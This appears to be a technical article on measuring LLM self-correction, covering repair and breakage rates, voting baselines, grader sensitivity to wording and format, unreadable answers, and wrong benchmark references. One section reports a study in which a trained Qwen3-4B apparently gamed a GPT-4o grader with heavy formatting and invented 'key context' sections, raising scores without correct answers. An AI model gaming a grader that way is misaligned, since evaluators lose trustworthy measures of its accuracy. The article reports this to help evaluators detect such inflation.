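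In experiments by Stav and colleagues with the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when it could revise, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. None of the other four models got worse at this game. A model that changes nearly every answer is not picking out its errors, and researchers can easily report the share of changed answers alongside the scores.

### Gains and losses in recent studies

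Zhang studied 29 open models on three tasks. One round of revision reduced accuracy in most tests on BoolQ (20 of 28), but in only a minority on GSM8K (10 of 28) and Corr2Cause (9 of 26), which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. These totals are somewhat uncertain because Zhang could recheck the complete records of only two of the 82 tests. None of the tasks requires a model to recall an obscure fact.

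Stav and colleagues tested five commercial and open models and found the clearest gains from revision where a model can check an answer directly. In their SAT task, a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. The model can check its values by substituting them into the formula, even though finding them can be hard. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it never changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gains were also larger for tasks that two model graders rated as easier to verify.

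They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. All five models improved, by 1.2 to 7.0 points, although only the two largest gains were statistically significant. This test is closer to factual recall than SAT is, and the results contradict the claim that intrinsic self-correction always fails.

The next table gives repair and breakage rates from both studies. The rates for Humanity's Last Exam are calculated from the shares of changed answers that Stav and colleagues published.

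| Model and task | First answers right | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% | +6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | +1.2 |

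Llama-3.1-70B was more than six times as likely to change a wrong answer on BoolQ as a right one, so it picked out its errors better than chance. Its score still fell because it started with over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its errors, but its score rose because it kept nearly all of its right answers.

Llama-3.1-8B had the same repair rate as the 70B model and a much higher breakage rate, yet it gained 25.5 points because it started so low. That starting score looks suspiciously low, since Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, recorded a first-answer score of 81.6% for the same model on a sample of GSM8K problems. The first answers in Zhang's test were therefore probably much worse than the model could manage, and a better first prompt might have raised the score more than revision did.

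DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, yet its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. Guessing may explain part of this gain, since a random guess on a question with five options is right 20% of the time. The test's creators had filtered out questions that leading models answered correctly, so the options a model is most likely to choose are often wrong, and switching to another option can raise its accuracy even if it doesn't know the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro began well above 20% and gained little. A model with DeepSeek's repair and breakage rates would have lost accuracy if it had started above about 22%.

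### Results on factual questions

Tie and colleagues compared a range of correction methods on about 100 questions sampled from each of seven datasets. Two of the datasets, HotpotQA and GPQA, depend heavily on knowledge. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The results are averages over several models.

| Method | HotpotQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80.8% | 18.6% |
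| Step-by-step reasoning, no revision | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without outside tools | 69.5% | 19.3% |
| Reflexion with outside tools | 88.0% | 26.9% |

On HotpotQA, Self-Refine gained 4.7 points without outside information, a respectable gain given the high starting score. Chain-of-Verification did no better than asking the model to reason step by step from the start. However, these results may be weak evidence about recall from memory. GPT-4o's first answers scored 89%, while GPT-4 scored 49% when Huang and colleagues withheld all documents and required an exact match. The GPT-4o test supplied supporting text, used more lenient grading, or both.

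The gains on GPQA are much larger, but the first answers scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. If a model switched every answer to a different option at random, its score would rise from 18.6% to about 27%. Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine did clearly better than that, so guessing cannot explain the whole gain. A score so far below chance may also mean that many first answers were in a format the grader could not use, in which case revision may have fixed the format.

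Tie and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Chain-of-Verification on HotpotQA, repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones. These are good rates, but the answers seem to have come from several models, so this was not purely self-correction. At these rates, correction stops raising accuracy once 89% of first answers are right. Claude's own first answers were 88% accurate, so correcting them would have gained about 0.2 points.

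Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked the same factual questions in two formats. They used a small version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and had six models revise their answers for five rounds. In one format, the models chose from a list of options. In the other, they wrote free text, which a model trained to judge truthfulness graded.

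With a direct prompt, the average free-text score fell from 73.3% to 72.6% and the average multiple-choice score rose from 57.5% to 61.9%. With step-by-step prompts, free text fell from 74.7% to 72.5% and multiple choice rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. The free-text average on these questions was already lower after the first revision with either prompt, although the researchers describe rapid early gains for free text. Results varied widely between models. With the direct prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 6 points in free text and Qwen2.5-3B lost 13.

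When asked in free text which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church, withdrew the claim in the next round, and eventually answered "None". In multiple choice, it moved from one wrong option to another and reached the right one only in the fifth round. Both sequences ended with the right answer, but a study that stopped after one round would have counted only the free-text sequence as a possible repair.

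The difference between the averages fits the distinction between recognizing an answer and recalling it, since a list of options already contains the right one. The comparison is inexact because the two formats had different graders. The free-text result is still more relevant, because most users who ask a factual question do not supply possible answers.

### Three baselines for a claim of improvement

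The simplest baseline is the unrevised first answer, written with the full instructions and any tools that the loop can use. Systems that revise selectively need this baseline too. Zhang trained a classifier to decide from the first answer whether revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. These results, which Zhang calls exploratory, show why selective revision should be compared with both keeping every first answer and revising every answer.

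A second baseline is a neutral second attempt. The researcher can show the model its draft and ask it to answer again, without asking for faults or hinting that there are any. A stricter version leaves out the draft and repeats the question. If the score rises as much as it does with the full self-correction loop, the criticism added nothing beyond the effect of a second attempt.

The third baseline uses the same amount of computing to generate independent answers. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. A two-round loop that uses five calls should therefore be compared with a vote among at least five answers. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, is more exact than counting calls, because each revision prompt also contains earlier text.

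Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Debate therefore gained 6.3 points over the single answer, and voting gained 11.5 with the same amount of computing. According to Jang and colleagues, Tran and Kiela similarly found in 2026 that voting recovers much of debate's advantage when both methods have the same computing budget. Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues compared revision with voting, so it is unclear how many of their gains would remain when measured against it.

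Voting may be a weaker baseline for factual questions than for arithmetic. The researcher must group different forms of the same answer, such as "Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst", before counting votes. Voting also fails when a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer is Wout Weghorst, and the model names him in four of ten answers and Virgil van Dijk in the other six, van Dijk wins the vote. Weghorst would win if the six wrong answers each named a different player. A critic that identifies the right name could do better than the vote in the first case, so questions with one dominant wrong answer are good for testing whether self-correction has a benefit that more sampling cannot provide.

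## Testing whether the score rewards wording and format

How the grader scores wording and format affects even a fair comparison of first and last answers. Revision can produce surface alignment, in which an answer fits the reference or the grader better while its facts stay the same. A researcher can test for this by changing only the wording and format of an answer and grading it again.

### Wording that matches the reference

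Suppose the question is "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" and the reference answer is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." Here are two possible answers and their word-overlap scores.

| Answer | True? | Words also in the reference | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in 1923. | No | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Cars first crossed it in March 1932. | Yes | 2 of 7 | 0.25 |

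The false sentence scores more than three times as high as the true one because it differs from the reference in only one word. Correcting the false sentence's date would raise its score by 0.11. Rewriting the true sentence to match the reference would raise its score by 0.75, although the new version would contain slightly less information. Under this measure, a self-correction loop can raise scores far more by rewording answers than by correcting them.

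ROUGE-L, a similar measure, scores an answer by the longest series of words it shares with the reference in the same order, even with other words in between. It gives each of these two sentences the same score as token F1 does. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a common rule that counts an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. Under this rule, the false sentence about the bridge would pass and the true one would fail.

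The rule also penalises long answers. If the reference has two words, such as "Wout Weghorst", no answer of more than 11 words can reach the 0.3 threshold, even if it contains both. In the experiments, responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold, whether or not they were accurate. Shortening an answer during revision can therefore be enough to change its mark from wrong to right.

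Three people also graded 200 answers that a small Mistral model gave to general-knowledge questions. ROUGE-L's agreement with the human grades was 0.142, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.723. The difference would probably be smaller in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

Overlap is an even weaker guide when answers are longer. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) tested a system on questions about stories, and each question had two reference answers. The two answers' average ROUGE-L score against each other was only 0.20, so even a typical reference answer would have failed the 0.3 rule.

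### Why a model grader is only a partial solution

A language model can recognise that "Cars first crossed it in March 1932" gives the same year as the reference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 graded nearly all sentence-length answers correctly when the reference was right. But other features of an answer can affect the grade a model gives it.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and to ignore their order and length. Five language models from 2026 hardly reacted to the order and tended to reject padded answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured. But emotional tone and invented citations still changed the newer models' verdicts. On questions with a definite answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the clearer of two correct answers 97% of the time. This fell to an average of 84% when one answer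 had padding or an emotional tone.

Some of those changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. The graders also compared two answers without a reference. A reference should limit the effect of style, but it does not always prevent it.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which the grader had the reference. Su's team trained several models with rewards, and in some runs GPT-4o graded answers to HotpotQA questions using SimpleQA's grading prompt. Rewarding the answers it marked correct made similar answers more likely. In one of 16 runs, the scores of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose suddenly after about 400 training steps, even on SimpleQA, whose questions were not used in training.

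On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of this model's responses as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, GPT-4o marked 5.3% as correct, and 8.0% contained the reference answer. Chance variation in the grading cannot explain the difference, because when GPT-4o graded the same responses five more times, it marked between 32.0% and 34.0% as correct each time.

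The trained model wrote longer responses with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of its responses also included an invented "key context" section, which may have raised the grader's scores through its content as well as its layout.

To test the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o add structure to existing responses without changing their answers, then grade them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting.

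| Version of Qwen3-4B | Questions | Original score | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
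| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting by GPT-4o raised the scores of the other versions by 7 to 13 points, but it lowered those of the version with the suspicious scores in three of its four tests. Su explains that this version already wrote in the style that the grader scored highest, but this does not fit its 10-point gain on SimpleQA after reformatting.

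The reformatting may also have changed the content. GPT-4o answers far more SimpleQA questions correctly than Qwen3-4B, so it may have corrected some responses despite the instruction to leave the answers alone. GPT-5's larger gains could have the same cause. Su does not report how many reformatted responses contained the reference answer, which would help show whether the gains came from layout or from corrected facts.

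The 6.7% figure is also imperfect because string matching misses paraphrases. But before training, string matching counted slightly more answers as correct than the grader did, so missed paraphrases are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 25 points after training.

In this case, hundreds of training updates had pushed the model towards whatever the grader accepted. A self-correction loop runs at answer time, does not change the model's weights, and should never receive the grader's verdicts. Revision therefore probably affects style less than training did. The effect could still matter if the critic and the grader reward the same features, for example because they are the same model.

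Su's team later switched to a five-line grading prompt in which they asked for a one-word verdict, and the problem did not return in many further runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since only one of the original 16 runs had the problem.

### Unreadable answers

For multiple-choice and numerical questions, a program often has to extract the final answer from a longer response to compare it with the reference. If the response reaches its length limit before stating the answer, or gives it in an unexpected format, the program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. A second attempt may then raise the score simply by producing an answer that the program can read.

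In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang measured how much this contributes to apparent self-correction. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4 12B in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its answer up to twice without outside feedback. The researchers divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

change = content + recovered − lost

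The content part covers questions on which both answers were readable. It is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. "Recovered" is the share where an unreadable first answer became right, and "lost" is the share where a right first answer became unreadable. The split is exact because questions with two unreadable answers count as wrong both times, so they do not affect the change.

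The largest gain among the 29 combinations came from Qwen3.5 9B on 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The split below is in numbers of questions, converted from percentages.

| First answer | Last answer | Part | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Content | +3 |
| Unreadable | Readable | Recovered | +55 |
| Readable | Unreadable | Lost | 0 |
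| Unreadable | Unreadable | None | 0 |
| | | Total | +58 |

The score rose by 14.5 percentage points, but only 0.75 points of that came from questions where both answers were readable. A reader who saw only the total could easily conclude that the model had corrected dozens of errors.

Results for other combinations, in percentage points, vary considerably.

| Model and task | Total change | Content | Recovered | Lost |
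|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | +3.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.5 2B gained 8 points on MMLU even though revision changed more readable answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions with short free-text answers, is an exception because nearly all of the 4B model's gain came from content.

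The same problem can make self-correction look harmful. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The revision prompt also led models to write long new solutions that reached the length limit before giving an answer. The researchers then used a worked example, asked for a brief review and allowed longer responses. The effect of revision changed from −6.8 points to +1.0 for Qwen3.5 4B on GSM8K, and from −5.3 to +8.0 for the 2B model on MMLU. It changed sign in four of the eight combinations the researchers ran with both sets of prompts.

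Most, but not all, of the difference came from readability. For the 2B model on GSM8K, the content part also improved, from about −9 points to −2.3, so the new prompts may have affected the models' reasoning as well as their formatting.

### Reading finished answers again

When an unreadable answer becomes a correct one, the model may have fixed the format, changed its answer, or both. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" to the end of each finished response. The model could then continue only with a valid letter or number, so every answer was readable. They did this for both the first and last responses and compared the scores again.

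If revision had only improved readability, the total change should now equal the content part from the original split. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the procedure closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. For Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU, the apparent gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points.

The remaining 5.3 points are hard to interpret. Revision may have corrected some unreadable answers, or the added phrase may have prompted the model to reconsider. A response cut off at the length limit might not have reached an answer. Revision would then have helped by giving the model room to finish its reasoning, but that isn't evidence that the model found an error. A longer limit for the first answer might have worked just as well.

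A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Using the earlier prompts, the researchers took unreadable first responses by Qwen3.5 4B to GSM8K problems and had the model continue from "Therefore, my final answer is". Continuing this way produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full revision procedure on the same problems. In six of the eight combinations where the check was reliable, the short continuation produced at least 80% as many right answers as revision.

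These results mostly concern small models and tasks other than factual recall. The researchers also tested two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Their scores rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and content contributed nothing on net to the gains. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so these runs are poor evidence about a carefully designed test.

TriviaQA comes closest to testing whether models can correct recalled facts, and the gain there was mainly in content. But a content gain in this split is not necessarily a gain in factual accuracy. Answers counted as right if they matched a reference string, so a reworded answer could have counted as a repair.

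Format problems matter much less in some studies. On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Errors in extracting the answer explained only 3.3% of the harmful changes and 3.5% of the helpful ones.

### Checks for any self-correction result

A study should report how many answers the scorer could read before and after revision. This number can differ greatly between models and tasks, even without self-correction. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang, 2026) found that, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 responses by Qwen models to mathematics problems ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 by DeepSeek models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a pattern-matching program failed to read 66.3% of EuroLLM 1.7B's answers on TruthfulQA but none of the 9B version's.

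*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses. If many answers are still unreadable, the researcher can separate the change in score due to content from the change due to format, then read the finished answers again with a restricted output. A model grader does not need a fixed answer format, but it cannot recover an answer from a response that ended before giving one.

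Researchers can also adapt Su's reformatting test to self-correction by converting the first and last answers to the same plain format, such as a single sentence without headings or explanation, and grading them again. If the score rose from 40% to 48% with the original answers but only from 43% to 45% with the plain versions, layout and explanation would account for most of the apparent gain. Researchers can test the same effect in the other direction by giving the first answers the style of the last ones.

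The conversion must not change any facts. For short answers, a program can often copy out the name, date or number. If a model does the conversion, it should not see the reference, and where possible it should not see the question either, since it might use them to improve the answer. Someone should then check a sample of the conversions against the originals for changed facts.

Paraphrases can show whether the grader favours the reference's wording. For a set of questions with known answers, the researcher writes a true answer and a false answer, then words each in two ways, one close to the reference and one far from it. In the bridge example, the missing fourth version would be "Cars first crossed it in March 1923." A reliable grader accepts both true versions and rejects both false ones.

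The results can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of true answers close to the reference and 80% of those far from it. If the only effect of revision is to move 20% of all answers from the second group to the first, the score rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points while accuracy stays the same. Model graders need this test too. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of how their bias varies with word overlap, found that they had difficulty judging even summaries with limited overlap.

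The researcher can also count the answers that became hedged or longer, because graders differ in how they treat an answer that names several candidates. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised SimpleQA's grading prompt partly to clarify how to grade such answers. A grader that Feng and colleagues designed gives them a base score of 0.25 out of 1. If revision adds second candidates, the researcher can regrade the answers under a rule that rejects multiple candidates and see how much of the gain remains.

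Repeated revision often makes answers longer. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers grew longer when a model kept refining them without judging whether each change was an improvement. The ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Graders reacted differently to padding in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, so whether extra length raises or lowers a score depends on the grader. Revision can also delete or weaken claims in long answers, so evaluators need to check individual claims as well as count words.

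## Testing what happens when the reference is wrong, old or incomplete

Even when wording and format no longer affect the score, the score depends on the reference. If the reference is false, a revision can lower the score by correcting an answer or raise it by introducing an error.

### How references fail

Some references are wrong from the start. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), which re-examined a test of how well systems remember earlier conversations, describes one reference that gives "15 weeks" as the time between two events. The events were 81 days apart, less than 12 weeks.

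Other references go out of date. The SelfAware dataset, released in 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, although it is now India.

A reference can also include only some of the right answers, or only part of one. Feng and colleagues audited the references for 52 general-knowledge questions and found that 11 reference lists were partly wrong. They could not decide about 3 more. They also found that one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its reference gave only the end.

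Longer answers often contain true details that the reference omits. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) studied models that extract facts from documents. Two model graders from other families judged that the documents supported 20.5% of the facts the benchmark counted as Qwen's errors, and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's. The reference lists had omitted these facts. These estimates rely on model judgments and concern extraction, but the same problem arises when a model writes a biography from memory. If revision adds a true detail that the reference lacks, a grader may count it as an error.

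### Error rates in factual benchmarks

SimpleQA's creators estimated that about 3% of its questions had errors. *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned version from Google researchers, suggests the problem is larger among difficult questions. After narrowing the set to 1,218 questions, the researchers compared each reference with other sources. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and 44 more because the sources' numbers differed by more than 5%.

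Those 145 questions are 12% of the set, but this is not an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole. When the researchers chose among similar questions earlier in the process, they preferred ones where three leading models' answers had all been marked incorrect. A wrong reference can cause a correct answer to be marked incorrect, so this step probably increased the share of wrong references.

Removing the questions and correcting some other references raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5. The researchers then gave numerical references an acceptable range, and the score rose to 58.4. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers in certain missions in 2019 was 8,282, and the new rule also accepts 8,333.

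Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated references in five older benchmarks. They selected the questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025 and compared these with the references. The last two columns show how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was outdated.

| Benchmark | Released | References out of date | Llama-3.1-8B wrongly marked down | GPT-4o mini wrongly marked down |
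|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 12% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 11% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 9% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 14% | 22% |

These percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions, so the outdated share of each whole benchmark is smaller. They are also rough, because about one in ten of the retrieved answers that people checked did not match the evidence. The figures for GPT-4o mini may be too high because the researchers also used it to extract the current answers from web pages. On Natural Questions, it apparently gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated reference.

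Newer benchmarks have errors too. *FineVerify* (2026) used a model to check each requirement of 200 difficult search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and people then confirmed errors in 10 of them. The true error rate is at least 5%, because people reviewed only the questions the system flagged. *VersionRAG* (2025) found that 3.3% of a sample of 120 references about documents with multiple versions were wrong or only partly correct, some because they followed the wrong order of versions.

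Testing on a second benchmark may not solve the problem, because it can contain the same wrong labels as the first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced many errors to older datasets whose labels newer benchmarks had copied unchanged.

### How wrong references distort a gain

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong references, and a grader that always follows the reference. Revision corrects 20 wrong answers to questions with correct references. It also corrects another 20 answers that made the same mistake as the reference.

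Revision has made 40 more answers true, raising accuracy by 4 percentage points. But the grader adds 20 for the repairs and subtracts 20 for the answers that no longer match the reference, so the measured gain is 0.

The error can also go the other way, because mistakes in references are often common ones that models have also learned. Suppose a question asks for the largest desert in the world and the reference is "the Sahara", although Antarctica is a larger desert. If a model first answers "Antarctica" and then switches to the more familiar "Sahara", its new answer is wrong but is marked correct. If this happens on 20 questions and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by 2 points while the measured score rises by 2.

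The next table lists the changes that can affect either number when the reference is wrong.

| First answer | Last answer | Change in true answers | Change in matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistake as the reference | True | +1 | −1 |
| Different mistake | True | +1 | 0 |
| True | Same mistake as the reference | −1 | +1 |
| True | Different mistake | −1 | 0 |
| Different mistake | Same mistake as the reference | 0 | +1 |
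| Same mistake as the reference | Different mistake | 0 | −1 |

On any one question, the measured and true changes in score differ by at most 2. If a share e of the references is wrong and the rest are complete, the measured gain can differ from the true gain by at most 2e. If 3% are wrong, the gains can differ by up to 6 percentage points. A real test is unlikely to reach this limit, but several of the gains in earlier sections are smaller than 6 points. A correct but incomplete reference can distort the gain by at most 1 per question, for example when revision replaces one true answer with another that the reference lists.

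### Testing graders with swapped references

These calculations assume that the grader follows the reference, and many model graders do not. Lee and colleagues tested whether graders follow it with about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: NQ-Open (search queries), PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (science). They added 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change at different speeds.

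They replaced each reference with a false one in two main ways. A random replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. A plausible replacement was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" as what Iceland is made of.

For every question, GPT-4o wrote one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. Thirteen graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families then judged both sentences against both references, using SimpleQA's grading prompt. The accuracy of a grader was

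ACC(a) = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ Σ_b 1[v(i, a, b) = y(a, b)]

Here N is the number of questions, a is the reference in the prompt (original or swapped), and b is the sentence under review. The grader's verdict on question i is v, and y is the verdict the instructions require, which is "correct" if a and b agree and "incorrect" if they don't. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when v and y match and 0 otherwise. A grader that accepted every sentence or rejected every sentence would score 50%.

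The largest drops were on SciQ. Each cell below gives a grader's accuracy with the original references and then with the swapped ones.

| Grader | Random replacements | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% → 58.3% | 97.3% → 86.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
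| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-5 and the larger Qwen reasoning model followed the false references much more often than the other models did. Reasoning alone did not ensure this, since the smaller Qwen reasoning model lost 40 points with random replacements. The plausible replacements, which are closer to the errors in real benchmarks, had a smaller effect. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 8 points on FreshQA to 22 on SciQ.

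Lee and colleagues attribute the drops to the answers the graders would give themselves. To test this, they took questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the replacement reference. On NQ-Open, the difference in accuracy between original and swapped references almost disappeared. The graders could follow a changed reference as long as it matched what they had learned.

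With random replacements on SciQ, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the grader had used its own knowledge. In one, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the grader rejected a matching answer because the enemy is really Shere Khan.

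### What a grader measures when it ignores the reference

Graders differ greatly in how they handle a wrong reference, which average accuracy doesn't show. These are the shares of answers that four graders accepted on SciQ with random replacements.

| Grader | False answers that match the reference | True answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reference-following | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
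| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 92.7% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers and most of the answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted more true answers than matching ones, so its knowledge often outweighed the reference. The small reasoning model accepted most answers of both types.

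Graders given the same answers and references can measure different gains in the earlier example, where revision repaired 20 answers and changed another 20 from matching a wrong reference to being correct. A grader that follows the reference measures a gain of 0. One that rejects both the old and new answers to the 20 questions with wrong references measures a gain of 20. One that relies on its own knowledge measures a gain of 40 if that knowledge is right.

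In this case the grader that ignores the reference gives the correct result, but only because its own information is accurate. A grader that has learned the same mistakes as the generator could reward those mistakes. Its score would then partly measure agreement between the two models, even if the published method describes it as agreement with a reference.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that a grader can use its own answer in this way even when it has no reference. The grader flagged 20% of correct answers to factual questions as wrong when it was given only the answer, and 54% when it was also given the question. The researchers suggest that the question led the model to form its own answer, which it then used as an internal reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

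### Why references are still useful

Models usually grade less accurately without references. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Without the references, 11 of 12 models lost between 5.6 and 19 points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, the best of the 12, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The exception was a very small model that scored below 50% both with and without references.

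Chalamalasetti and Vajjala found in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* that graders without a reference also tend to pass wrong answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models are often better at identifying right answers than wrong ones. It tested a grader that answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference. This helped the grader reject wrong answers when its own answer was right, but made it more likely to reject right answers when its own was wrong.

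In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to choose the better of two responses. With a standard prompt and no reference, the models agreed with human choices 72.3% of the time. With a reference written by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it, they agreed 79.1% of the time. Better instructions without a reference raised the figure to only 73.7%, so most of the gain came from adding the reference.

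The models also agreed with one another more often, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%. That is weaker evidence, since graders that read the same reference can agree because they repeat its errors. These tests also measured overall preferences, of which factual accuracy was only one part.

References help most when a question has one acceptable answer. On such questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a reference raised a grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers the grader flagged and the share of right answers it passed. The opposite happened with news summaries, because an article can have many good summaries. Given the article, the grader wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a reference summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the grader treated details missing from that summary as errors.

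Feng and colleagues designed a grader that combines references with other evidence. It accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it detects a false statement about what was asked, and it checks other answers against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. Its average error on right and wrong answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best grader that used only references. Most of the improvement came from accepting true answers that were missing from the references. Because it accepts most matching answers, it would probably still accept "the Sahara" in the desert example.

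### Running a swap test

A researcher can adapt the experiment by Lee and colleagues to check the grader in a self-correction study:

1. Choose about 200 questions with references that people have confirmed.
2. Write a plausible false reference of the same type for each, such as another year or another footballer, and check that it is false.
3. Write one short answer that states the true reference and one that states the false one, in the same style as the answers in the study.
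4. Grade both answers against both references, with the same model and prompt as in the study.
5. Report the acceptance rate for each of the four combinations.

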